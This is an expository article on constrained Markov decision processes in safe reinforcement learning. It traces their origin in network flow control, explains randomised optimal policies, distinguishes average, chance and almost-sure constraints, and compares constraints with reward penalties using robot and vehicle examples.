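# Physical safety constraints in reinforcement learning for automated vehicles, mobile robots and communication networks

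## Reinforcement learning with constraints and its origin in network control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a high total reward. Researchers use it to train controllers for systems such as automated vehicles, mobile robots and communication networks. These systems also have physical limits that must hold whatever the reward. A car must not hit a pedestrian, a robot arm must not damage its own joints, and a network link cannot carry more traffic than its capacity. Researchers usually include these limits in the learning problem by using a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a model in which the controller maximises its expected reward while keeping one or more expected costs within given limits. The model predates its use for safety. In the early 1980s, network engineers were already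 solving problems of this form to limit average delay.

### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot delivers medicines along a hospital corridor and makes one decision every second. Its *state* is the information it bases each decision on. A real robot's state would include position, speed, battery charge and sensor readings, but this example has only two states, a clear corridor and a corridor with a person in it. The robot has two *actions*, driving fast and driving slowly. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number that measures progress on the task. The reward is 2 for a second of fast driving and 1 for a second of slow driving. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always drive fast" is a policy, and so is "drive fast when the corridor is clear, otherwise toss a coin".

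The corridor changes from second to second, partly by chance. *Transition probabilities* give the likelihood of each next state, given the present state and action. If knowing the earlier history would not improve that prediction, the process has the Markov property, and the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process (MDP).

What counts is the reward over the whole run. The usual measure is the *expected return*, a sum in which later rewards weigh less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less: with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now. Writing sₜ and aₜ for the state and action at step t, r for the reward, and E for the average over everything that chance might do, the expected return of a policy π is

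J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ].

If the transition probabilities are known, the best policy can be calculated. Reinforcement learning is for the more common case in which they are unknown and the controller has to improve its policy from experience. In this corridor, the best policy in either case is for the robot to always drive fast, because the reward doesn't take the person into account.

### Adding costs and budgets

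A CMDP adds a second kind of number. The *cost*, recorded at each step separately from the reward, measures a safety violation or the use of a limited resource. For the robot, let the cost be 1 for every second of fast driving with a person in the corridor, and 0 otherwise. The designer also sets a *cost budget*, d, the most expected cost that a policy may incur. There can be several costs, each with its own budget: one for close passes, one for motor heat, one for battery charge. In the form that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought into modern machine learning, the problem with m costs reads

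maximise over π:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ,  for i = 1, …, m.

A policy that meets every budget is *feasible*, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. Each budget limits the discounted total cost, so the cost it allows per step depends on γ. With γ = 0.99, the weights γᵗ add up to 100, so a budget of 5 allows a steady cost of 0.05 per step.

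The other common version replaces discounted sums with long-run averages:

maximise over π:  lim (1/T) E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to:  lim (1/T) E[ Σₜ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ,  for i = 1, …, m,

where the sums run over the first T steps and T grows without end. This version suits a system that never stops. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2022), in *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a battery-powered wireless transmitter with a queue of packets waiting to go out. The aim is to use as little power as possible on average, and the constraint is a ceiling on the average length of the queue. A good policy saves its high-power transmissions for moments when the queue is long or the channel is good.

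The discounted version counts an early violation more heavily against the budget than a late one. The long-run average version weights all moments equally, and any finite number of violations has no effect on the average over an infinite run.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

In an example of the average version, a person is in the corridor for one second in five, whatever the robot does, and the budget is 0.05, or one second of fast driving near a person in every twenty seconds of operation. Without randomisation, there are only four policies. Two of them involve fast driving near people 0.2 of the time, which is four times the budget. The better of the other two is to drive fast when the corridor is clear and slowly when it is not. It earns 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 per second and uses none of the budget.

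If the robot now drives fast past a person with probability one quarter, the cost becomes 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, exactly the budget, and the reward rises to 1.85. No feasible policy does better, so this is the correct answer to the problem as posed, though a disturbing one for a machine that moves among patients.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that an ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting point and needs neither memory nor randomisation. In a constrained MDP (CMDP), the optimal policy may have to randomise, and it generally depends on where the process starts, as Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) point out in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. From some starting points there may be no feasible policy. Memory is still unnecessary in a finite CMDP, because a randomised policy that uses only the present state can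 achieve any costs and rewards that a policy using the full history can.

An optimal policy needs little randomisation. With K constraints, some optimal policy uses at most K actions beyond the one per state that a deterministic policy would use, according to a theorem that Zadorojniy and Shwartz cite from the standard book on the subject, by the engineer Eitan Altman. With a single constraint, the coin therefore appears in only one state, as it does in the corridor. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a 1996 mathematics paper, extends the bound to problems with countably infinite states and continuous ranges of actions. Zadorojniy and Shwartz add that, with a single constraint, the engineer need only change the bias of the coin if the budget moves within a certain range. Raising the robot's budget from 0.05 to 0.06 raises the probability of a fast pass from 25 to 30 per cent and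 leaves the rest of the policy unchanged.

### Solving a small CMDP exactly

When the states and actions are few and someone knows the transition probabilities, an exact solution is available. The trick is to stop searching over policies and search over how often each state and action occur together. Write x(s, a) for the share of time in which the process is in state s and the controller takes action a. These shares form what the literature calls an *occupation measure*. The corridor has four of them, and the problem becomes

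maximise:  2·x(clear, fast) + x(clear, slow) + 2·x(person, fast) + x(person, slow)

subject to:  x(person, fast) ≤ 0.05,

with the two "clear" shares adding up to 0.8, the two "person" shares adding up to 0.2, and no share below zero. Every line is a weighted sum of the unknowns, so this is a *linear program*, a type of problem for which efficient solvers have existed for decades. Its solution is 0.8, 0, 0.05 and 0.15. To recover the policy, divide each share by the total for its state: 0.05 / 0.2 gives the one-in-four probability of a fast pass.

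In most problems the actions influence which states come next, and the fixed totals of 0.8 and 0.2 give way to a balance equation for each state s:

Σₐ x(s, a) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

where P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s from state s′ after action a′, and the sum on the right runs over all such pairs. In words, the process enters each state as often as it occupies it. The shares must also add up to 1. Singh and colleagues attach a condition to this average-cost program: under any fixed policy the process must settle into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, and not get trapped in one of several separate regions.

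The discounted version has the same form, but the right-hand side of the balance equation becomes (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′), where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s and x(s, a) is now a discounted share of time. The budget must also shrink to (1 − γ)dᵢ, because the shares add up to 1 while the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) prints the program with scaled shares but an unscaled budget, which makes the limit one hundred times too loose when γ = 0.99.

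The linear program also explains why so little randomisation is necessary. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the region that the constraints allow. At a corner, there are at most as many non-zero unknowns as equations, and there is one equation per state and one per cost constraint. Each state that the process visits needs at least one action with a non-zero share, which leaves at most one extra action per constraint.

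The method cannot handle large problems or unknown dynamics, because it needs a variable for every pair of state and action and a full table of transition probabilities. A legged robot has continuous joint angles and velocities, so neither its state-action pairs nor its transition probabilities can be fully listed. Achiam and colleagues start from the observation that small, known problems can be solved exactly, but high-dimensional control lacks good methods.

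### From telephone calls to collisions

The early problems came from computer networks. A network that admits more packets delivers more of them per second, up to a point, but each packet also waits longer in the queues. Lazar (1981), in *Optimal control of queueing networks*, asked how to admit traffic to maximize throughput while keeping the average delay under a bound. Lazar (1983) solved this for a class of networks in *Optimal flow control of a class of queueing networks in equilibrium*, and for a single queue with random arrivals and service times in *The throughput time delay function of an M/M/1 queue*. The best control is a window, which lets the source send at full rate until a set number of packets are unacknowledged, then stops it until acknowledgements come back. The tolerable average delay, the maximum offered load and the network's service capacity determine the window's size.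 Lazar and Hsiao later extended the approach to several classes of traffic in *Optimal flow control of multiclass queueing networks with partial information*, using a linear program to find the solution.

Nain and Ross (1986), in *Optimal priority assignment with hard constraint*, studied classes of customers that compete for one server. They minimised a weighted sum of the average queue lengths of all classes except one, while capping the average queue length of the remaining class. The optimal policy was a fixed order of priority with some randomisation added. The constraint was "hard" in that no gain for the other classes could justify breaking it, but it limited only the average, so the queue could still exceed the limit at times.

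Altman turned this line of work into a general theory. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, a low probability of losing data and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost subject to upper limits on the others. (Maximising a reward is the same problem with the sign reversed.) Altman's later handbook chapter, *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, helps explain why networks needed such a theory. Telephony, data and cable television had long run on separate networks, and every call in the old telephone network needed the same resources and the same quality. When one network had to carry voice, video and data together, each kind of traffic had its own requirements for bandwidth, loss and delay, and deciding whether to admit a call became much harder. Under asynchronous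 transfer mode, one of the main network designs of the time, a user could make a contract with the network that bounded loss probability, delay and throughput for the whole session, provided the user's traffic stayed within agreed limits. Optimising one further quantity subject to several such bounds is more or less a CMDP.

Machine learning researchers adopted the model for different reasons. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product. If the arm is free to try anything, it could damage itself or the plant around it, or hurt people working nearby. They cite an earlier heuristic method for finding policies under constraints, published by Uchibe and Doya in 2007. Their own contribution was a general method for training neural networks, with a guarantee that each successive policy during training would come close to meeting its budgets.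 They tested it on simulated walking and running robots.

Two years later, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safety during learning, and already called the CMDP its "de-facto standard". The paper also introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated test environments that report reward and cost separately, plus nine simpler ones for debugging. It recommended measuring three things for any algorithm: the task performance of the final policy, whether that policy meets its budgets, and the average cost over the whole of training. The third matters because a robot that learns in the real world can do damage while it is still learning. OpenAI's public announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without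 having any. By 2026, Kushwaha and colleagues were describing the CMDP as the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning.

The equations barely changed as constrained reinforcement learning moved from networks to vehicles and robots, but the cost came to represent collisions rather than delay. Limiting the average makes sense for delay, because a user who waits a little longer for one packet and a little less for the next loses almost nothing. Collisions do not cancel out this way. If the cost counts collisions and the limit is an average of 0.01 per trip, a policy that crashes once in a hundred trips is feasible, and if it earns more reward, it ranks above a policy that never crashes.

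## What the motivating examples mean by a hard constraint

Researchers who use CMDPs for safety mostly introduce them with examples of things that must never happen, and seldom with a tolerable rate of crashes. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) starts with an automated car that has to reach its destination as quickly as possible without crossing the middle of the road. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) mentions blackouts in power grids, crashes in automated driving, and damage to robots from a single bad action. Kushwaha and colleagues add the radiation dose that reaches a patient's organs, the voltage and current in a power grid, and the temperature and pressure in a chemical reactor.

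In the communications literature, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) gives the example of a wireless sensor that should send as many packets as possible while keeping its average power consumption below a limit. Aygün, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *A Constrained RL Approach for Cost-Efficient Delivery of Latency-Sensitive Applications*, consider a network that carries traffic for applications such as remote surgery and automated driving. Each link can carry a limited number of packets per time slot, and a packet that arrives after its deadline is useless.

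Papers in both fields describe many of these limits as "hard" or "strict", meaning that no amount of reward should justify a violation. But these terms cover three quite different situations.

### Events, physical limits and promises

A collision is physically possible but must not happen. The car will hit the wall if the controller steers it there, so only the controller and whatever supervises it can prevent the collision. Crossing the centre line, blacking out a grid and overdosing a patient are events of the same kind.

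A link's capacity is a physical limit that no controller can exceed. If a link carries 100 packets per slot and 120 are waiting, 100 go out and the other 20 wait or are lost. A policy needs no training to respect this limit, but it can learn which packets to send first and which to drop. Aygün and colleagues therefore build capacity into the set of actions the controller can choose from. A vaccine shortage, another example in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, is also a physical limit, since a health service cannot inject doses it does not have.

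A latency or reliability target permits failures up to a stated rate. Aygün and colleagues describe their deadlines as strict, and the network does drop each packet as soon as its lifetime runs out. But the constraint on the controller only requires that the long-run share of packets arriving on time reach a target. If the target is 95 per cent, one packet in twenty may miss its deadline. *LOLLA* (2026), which concerns a transmitter that adapts its data rate to the state of the channel, similarly limits the long-run share of data blocks that the receiver fails to decode. *Fast Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient Wireless Communications* (2010) constrains average delay, explaining that conditions vary by chance and so no controller can guarantee a maximum wait for every packet.

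One way to tell a physical limit from a forbidden event is to ask what happens when the controller commands too much. A link cannot carry more packets than its capacity allows, so the extra packets are not sent. A robot's motor, however, may well deliver too much torque and strip the gears. Exceeding a torque rating is therefore a forbidden event, like a collision, even though the rating is a number on a data sheet, like a link's capacity. Limits on transmission power can be of either kind. An amplifier cannot exceed its maximum output, but the legal limit may be well below that maximum, in which case the controller could exceed it.

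In *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) class all three as hard constraints. Their table of hard constraints for wireless systems includes transmit power, end-to-end latency, reliability, collision avoidance and the energy budget of a drone swarm. They assign transmit power and collision avoidance to safety shields or hardware limits, and latency, reliability and energy to the learning algorithm. Shields or hardware also enforce one of their *soft* constraints, the stability of a swarm's formation, so whether a constraint is hard doesn't determine how it is enforced. Elsewhere, they class average energy budgets as soft. The word "average" may explain the difference, since a drone can use more than its average on one flight but cannot fly on an empty battery.

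### The mathematical forms

A constraint can apply to a total or to each step, and it can apply on average or to every run. Suppose that an episode, such as one delivery trip, runs from step 0 to step H, and that the cost c(sₜ, aₜ) is never negative. The two standard CMDP forms are the *cumulative constraint*, which limits the expected discounted total, and the *average constraint*, which limits the long-run expected cost per step. Under either, a terrible run is acceptable if enough other runs are good. A *chance constraint* limits how often terrible runs occur. Let B be the set of states that the designer forbids, such as every state in which the car touches a pedestrian, and let δ be the highest acceptable probability of entering one. The constraint is then

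P( sₜ is in B for at least one t from 0 to H ) ≤ δ.

The designer has to choose the period as well as the probability. A 1 per cent chance of a collision per year is a far stricter limit than 1 per cent per trip.

An *instantaneous constraint* applies to each step separately:

c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ dₜ,  for every t.

The limit dₜ may change over time, as a speed limit does along a road. If the outcome depends partly on chance, the designer must also decide how certain compliance has to be. An *almost-sure constraint* requires it with probability 1, and can apply to each step or to the total:

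P( c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ dₜ ) = 1,  for every t;

P( Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d ) = 1.

A weaker, instantaneous form limits only the expected cost at each step, E[ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dₜ. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (2015) gives an example in which several automated vehicles search a disaster area, and the constraint limits the probability that a vehicle is in a dangerous region at each step. This is easy to confuse with a chance constraint. If that probability is 1 per cent at each of a hundred steps, the probability of entering the region at least once could be anything from 1 to 100 per cent. It is 1 per cent if the vehicle stays in the region throughout 1 per cent of runs and never enters it in the others, and 100 per cent if the vehicle is there for exactly one step in every run, chosen uniformly at random.

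The choice between an average and an instantaneous constraint can decide whether a robot breaks. Suppose a joint is rated for 40 newton-metres, and the controller applies 39 for 999 steps and 60 for one. If the constrained quantity is the torque itself, the average is 39.02, which satisfies the average constraint, but the step at 60 violates the instantaneous constraint and might damage the joint.

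These distinctions show how much the formal constraint in some papers differs from the opening example. Shi and colleagues use a constraint close to their example. In their model, an action is safe only if every next state with nonzero probability keeps the cost within the limit, which is an almost-sure instantaneous constraint. Liu and colleagues begin with a car that must not cross the middle of the road, but they adopt a cumulative constraint on expected cost. If the cost is 1 for each step over the line, the car may cross it as long as the expected number of such steps per trip stays within the budget, which their formal set-up requires to be above zero.

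Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge a similar gap in *SafeRL-Kit*, a toolkit for comparing safe driving algorithms. The cost is 1 whenever the car hits something or leaves the road, and the stated goal is zero cost at every step, but all five algorithms run with limits above zero, 0.02 for one and 0.1 for the others. *SafeRL-Kit* concedes that constraining the expected cost over whole trips inevitably allows some unsafe trips. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) goes further and calls such constraints inapplicable to the limits that safety engineers commonly use, which have to hold in each state.

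### Which forms convert into which

An algorithm designed for one form of constraint may still help with another. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven forms and examine when one can replace another. In an exact conversion, the same policies satisfy the old constraint and the new one. In a *conservative approximation*, every policy that satisfies the new constraint also satisfies the old one, but the new constraint excludes some acceptable policies.

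A limit on the expected time in forbidden states converts easily into a cumulative constraint: set the cost to 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. Converting a total into a limit at each step takes more work. Wachi and colleagues use the budget that remains, which starts at η₀ = d and changes after each step according to

ηₜ₊₁ = ( ηₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ) ) / γ.

Dividing by γ accounts for discounting. Because costs are never negative, later steps cannot restore budget already used, so the total stays within d exactly when each step's cost is no more than the remaining budget. An almost-sure limit on the total therefore becomes an almost-sure limit at each step. Applying the same argument to expected values turns the standard cumulative constraint into the expected instantaneous one. For a battery without discounting, the remaining budget is the charge above the reserve, which the robot already measures.

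The new limit at each step has to depend on the cost accumulated so far, so a designer could not write the limits down beforehand as a fixed list of numbers. For example, with two steps and a total budget of 1, costs of 1 and then 0 are acceptable, and so are 0 and then 1. Fixed limits that allow both sequences must be at least 1 at each step, so they also allow 1 and then 1, which is twice the budget. A practical algorithm can adjust the limit by including the remaining budget in the state, as Sauté RL, one of the methods in the survey, does.

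A chance constraint has only a conservative approximation among these forms. The probability of ever entering a forbidden state cannot be higher than the expected number of steps spent in forbidden states:

P( sₜ is in B for at least one t ) ≤ E[ number of steps in B ].

A policy that keeps the right-hand side below δ therefore satisfies the chance constraint. The substitute is stricter than necessary because an incident that lasts ten steps counts ten times. The substitute also requires an undiscounted count.

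Wachi and colleagues give no conversion between the expected forms and the almost-sure ones. An almost-sure constraint implies the expected one, since a total that never exceeds d cannot exceed it on average. The reverse holds only in special cases, such as a budget of exactly zero. Almost-sure constraints usually give more safety and less reward, and Wachi and colleagues leave the choice to the needs of the application. They do not discuss the possibility that no policy satisfies an almost-sure constraint. Shi and colleagues avoid one popular family of models for this reason. In those models every state is eventually reachable from every other, so no algorithm could be certain of avoiding the unsafe ones. A car in ordinary traffic faces a similar problem unless its designer assumes that other drivers will not do certain things.

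Reviewers also disagree about whether instantaneous or cumulative constraints are harder to work with. Kushwaha and colleagues consider instantaneous constraints significantly harder, because the policy has to stay within the limit at every step, regardless of random events. Wachi and colleagues consider them easier, both in theory and in practice. Shi and colleagues draw a distinction that suggests when each view is right. If only actions can be unsafe, the controller can check each step separately, without predicting a long sum of future costs. If a harmless-looking action can lead to a state with no safe way out, the controller has to look ahead, and most of that advantage disappears.

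### Safety during training and safety afterwards

A finished policy may satisfy its constraint even though the controller violated it thousands of times while learning. A survey by Wachi and colleagues sorts algorithms by whether they guarantee safety after training has converged, during training as well, or neither. Algorithms for cumulative constraints are typically designed to make the final policy safe and only encourage safety along the way, while those for instantaneous constraints are typically meant to keep training safe too. The survey lists many popular methods as having neither guarantee. One is Constrained Policy Optimization, although Achiam and colleagues proved that each successive policy it produces would come close to satisfying the constraints. Offline learning avoids violations during training because the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded data and doesn't touch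 the real system until it has finished. Its policy may still be unsafe when the machine first uses it.

A controller that learns on the real system needs to know something safe to do at the start. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) points out that a controller that knows nothing about the constraint will inevitably violate it while learning. Liu and colleagues therefore give their algorithm a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the budget by a margin. The algorithm uses this policy until it has enough data to judge others, and then considers only policies that look safe under a pessimistic estimate of their cost. Shi and colleagues assume that the algorithm starts with a known set of safe states and actions. They also assume that it already knows which states could follow each action, but not how likely each one is.

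Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, defend the first of these assumptions by arguing that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. This is true of a parked car or a robot arm at rest, but much less clear for a car at motorway speed or a drone in the air, where doing nothing may cause an accident.

"Zero violation" during training can also allow collisions. In the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, it means that, with high probability, the policy used in every episode has an *expected* cost within the limit. If the limit is 0.01 collisions per trip and the policy's expected cost is 0.005, a trip that ends in a collision still counts as an episode without a violation. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021), whose motivating cases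 include power systems and automated vehicles, uses the phrase in a similar sense. It aims for a slightly tighter limit than the real one, so that errors in learning don't push the expected cost over the real limit.

### When a safe trip pays for a crash

Researchers who study learning over many episodes need a way to add up the violations. Let vₖ be the expected cost of the policy used in episode k, minus the budget, so that a positive vₖ is a violation and a negative one is slack. The simplest total, v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K, lets slack in one episode cancel a violation in another.

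Suppose that the budget is 0.1 collisions per trip. On the first trip the controller tries a policy that is certain to crash, so v₁ = 0.9. On the next nine it uses a policy that never crashes, so each of them contributes −0.1. The total is zero, and the record looks perfect. As Stradi and colleagues object, avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash. They count *positive violation* instead:

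max(0, v₁) + max(0, v₂) + … + max(0, v_K).

This comes to 0.9 in the example, because the nine safe trips count as zero. But when no strictly safe policy is known beforehand, Liu and colleagues sum the signed values before taking the positive part, max(0, v₁ + … + v_K), which again gives zero. They guarantee that this quantity stays bounded however long the learning continues, which allows a bad episode if there is enough slack in others to offset it. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) lists several other studies whose measures let safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

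Positive violation is a better measure, but a "hard" guarantee based on it can still be loose. The 2025 paper describes three settings that the literature calls hard constraints. In one, the controller satisfies the constraint in every episode with high probability. In another, the total positive violation never exceeds a fixed limit. In the weakest, the total may grow forever, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it grew with the square root of the number of episodes, for example, a total of 100 after 10,000 episodes would become 1,000 after a million, even though the average violation per episode would fall from 0.01 to 0.001.

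Cancellation can also happen within a single episode. In *Goal-Oriented Bundle Management and Flow Control for Deep-Space Communications via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a relay forwards data from several sources, and a fairness constraint requires it to deliver enough fresh data from each. The cost can be negative, so extra service at one time makes up for a shortfall at another. This is reasonable for fairness over a whole episode. If a car's cost worked the same way, leaving extra room around one cyclist would offset brushing against the next. Requiring the cost to be non-negative prevents this, and the conversions by Wachi and colleagues assume that it is.

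Even positive violation leaves the averaging inside the expectation in place. A policy that crashes at exactly the budgeted rate has vₖ = 0 in every episode, so it incurs no violation.

### Choosing a form for five examples

The right form of constraint depends mainly on whether a good period can make up for a bad one, and on how much of the outcome the controller determines.

| Example | Form that fits | Reason |
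|---|---|---|
| Collision | Chance constraint over a long period of use, with a very small δ | Safe trips do not undo a crash. Other road users behave partly by chance, so an almost-sure constraint is realistic only under assumptions about what they can do. |
| Joint torque | Instantaneous constraint at every control step | A single excess can damage the joint, and low torque at other times does not repair it. The controller can check the command before sending it. |
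| Link capacity | Instantaneous limit built into the available actions | The link cannot carry more, whatever the policy. Excess traffic waits or the network drops it. |
| Packet deadline | Average constraint on the share of late or lost packets | Traffic and channel conditions vary by chance, and the promise to the user is a rate. An application that cannot tolerate several losses in a row needs a further constraint. |
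| Battery reserve | Almost-sure constraint on the total energy used between charges | Consumption adds up, but energy saved on one trip cannot rescue a robot stranded on another. The charge above the reserve is the remaining budget. |

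## Why a constraint is used instead of a penalty in the reward

Instead of imposing a constraint, a designer could subtract a fixed penalty p from the reward for each violation. The controller then maximises the expected total of r − p·c. This is an ordinary MDP, so any standard learning algorithm can be used. In *Position*, a paper about deep learning in general, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) say this convenience is one reason penalties are popular. But they argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement.

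The argument for a constraint has three premises:

1. Designers can say how often a violation is acceptable, but not what a crash is worth in units of reward.
2. A fixed penalty gives a different violation rate whenever the reward for the task changes.
3. Limits in different units, such as collisions and motor temperature, do not fit on one scale.

If these three arguments hold, the designer should state the limit separately from the reward. Each argument faces objections, which are easier to judge with an example.

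### Two routes

A delivery vehicle can take a fast route or a detour. The fast route earns an average of 10 per trip, and 5 per cent of trips on it end in a collision. The detour earns 6 and never leads to a collision. (Real collision rates are of course far lower.)

With a penalty p for each collision, the fast route scores 10 − 0.05p and the detour scores 6, so the two are equal at p = 80. The best policy always takes the fast route when p is below 80 and always takes the detour when p is above it. However finely the designer tunes the penalty, the collision rate jumps from 5 per cent to zero at that point.

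Suppose the designer will accept a collision on 1 per cent of trips. In the CMDP, the vehicle takes the fast route with probability 0.2, because 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and its expected reward is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8. No fixed penalty makes this mixture the only optimal policy. With a collision penalty of exactly 80, it scores 6, but so does every other mixture of the two routes, including always taking the fast route.

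If customers pay more for speed and the fast route earns 14, the switching penalty rises to 160, because 14 − 0.05 × 160 = 6. A penalty of 100, which prevented all collisions before the change, no longer prevents any.

| Rule | Fast route earns 10 | Fast route earns 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 | Always the detour: reward 6, no collisions | Always the fast route: reward 14 before penalties, collisions on 5% of trips |
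| Budget of 1% | Fast route on a fifth of trips: reward 6.8, collisions on 1% | Fast route on a fifth of trips: reward 7.6, collisions on 1% |

### Naming a rate or naming a price

Designers often have to meet limits set by others, such as thresholds for safety, fairness or computing resources, and Ramirez and colleagues consider such cases. A designer who is given a maximum failure rate can enter it directly into a CMDP as a constraint, whereas using a penalty requires working out what penalty size will produce that rate.

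However, choosing a budget also implicitly sets how much reward to give up to avoid a collision. If the designer loosens the budget from 1 to 2 per cent, the vehicle can take the fast route on two fifths of trips, and the reward rises from 6.8 to 7.6. That is 0.8 more reward for 0.01 more collisions per trip, or 80 per collision. If the reward for the fast route is 14, the figure is 160. By keeping the budget at 1 per cent, the designer gives up that much reward for each further collision avoided.

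Someone who knows how much a collision should count against speed should prefer the penalty. If the right penalty for a collision is exactly 100, the vehicle should take the detour when the reward for speed is 10 and the fast route when it is 14. An ambulance takes risks in traffic that a parcel van should not, because more depends on its speed. The first premise is therefore convincing only where people refuse to let the benefit of speed determine how much risk is acceptable.

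Those who call a constraint "hard" refuse to accept more risk for more reward, but with a budget of 1 per cent the vehicle still accepts a 5 per cent risk on some trips for 4 more units of reward. Only a budget of zero rules that out. It lowers the reward by just 0.8 per trip here, but Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a budget can ruin performance on the task. There are also quantities for which nobody has a threshold in mind. A designer may want a smoother ride without being able to say how much jerk is too much, and Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend a penalty for such preferences.

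### When the task reward changes

Designers often change rewards, partly because the first attempt can produce behaviour nobody wanted. Roy, Girgis and colleagues give such behaviour as a reason to use constraints in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*. With a fixed penalty, each change to the rest of the reward can also change the level of safety, as it did for the vehicle.

Retuning the penalty works, but each attempt takes a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a neural network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. They tried one penalty that was too weak and one that was too strong, then repeatedly tested values in between. They needed seven training runs to get close to the target, while a constrained method can reach it in one.

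Another option is to make the penalty enormous, but this works only when some route is perfectly safe. If the detour is perfectly safe, a penalty of a million would keep the vehicle on it under any plausible reward, and a constraint with a budget of zero would select the same policy. If the detour had a collision risk of one in a thousand, the same penalty would reduce the expected reward by 1,000 per trip and the vehicle would do best to stay parked, whereas a constraint with a budget of 1 per cent would let it drive.

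Ramirez and colleagues also object to penalties on grounds of accountability. An inspector can check whether a system stays within a budget, and anyone can see when the designer relaxes the budget. Lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement too, but it looks like routine tuning. The objection matters most where nobody measures violations, because inspectors can hold a team to a published collision rate under either method.

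### Several limits at once

A mobile robot may have one limit on collisions per trip, another on motor temperature and a third on battery use. Each limit can keep its own unit if it is a constraint, whereas a designer who uses penalties must convert all three into reward. The designer must also choose the penalties together, since changing one changes the behaviour that the others act on. Ramirez and colleagues add that a penalty tuned for one task may fail on another, because its effect depends on the scale of the other terms in the reward.

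Yet the usual algorithms for CMDPs also put reward and costs on one scale. They subtract λ₁c₁ + λ₂c₂ + … from the reward, where each λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that the algorithm adjusts until the policy meets the limits. The designer no longer has to choose the weights, but the algorithm still has to find them, and differences in units can make this harder. The method in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) needed a correction so that it would not depend on the relative numerical scales of reward and cost. The third premise is therefore a good reason to state limits separately, but the learning algorithm must still handle differences in scale.

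### Is a constraint only a well-tuned penalty?

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* states that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If so, it should be possible to turn any constraint into a reward. One would find the right multiplier, λ*, subtract λ*·c from the reward and solve the resulting ordinary MDP. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, encourages this view by calling the converted problem "equivalent".

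*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, calls this reasoning a fallacy. An ordinary MDP never needs a randomised policy, so if the conversion worked, a CMDP would never need one either. The two-route example shows that a CMDP can sometimes need one. At λ* = 80, the right mixture earns the highest penalised reward, but the wrong mixtures earn the same, so maximising that reward doesn't identify the right one.

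Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even against an opponent who picks at random, but only random play is safe against one who adapts. In the route example, the penalty weight λ corresponds to the opponent. Suppose the vehicle's score is its reward minus λ × (collision rate − 0.01), so that it loses points when its collision rate is above the budget and gains points when the rate is below it. The fast route scores 10 − 0.04λ, which falls as λ rises, and the detour scores 6 + 0.01λ, which falls as λ drops. The one-in-five mixture scores 6.8 for any λ.

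Other fixed rewards work no better than a collision penalty. A mixture of the two routes earns the weighted average of the rewards the designer gives them, so it can never earn more than the better route.

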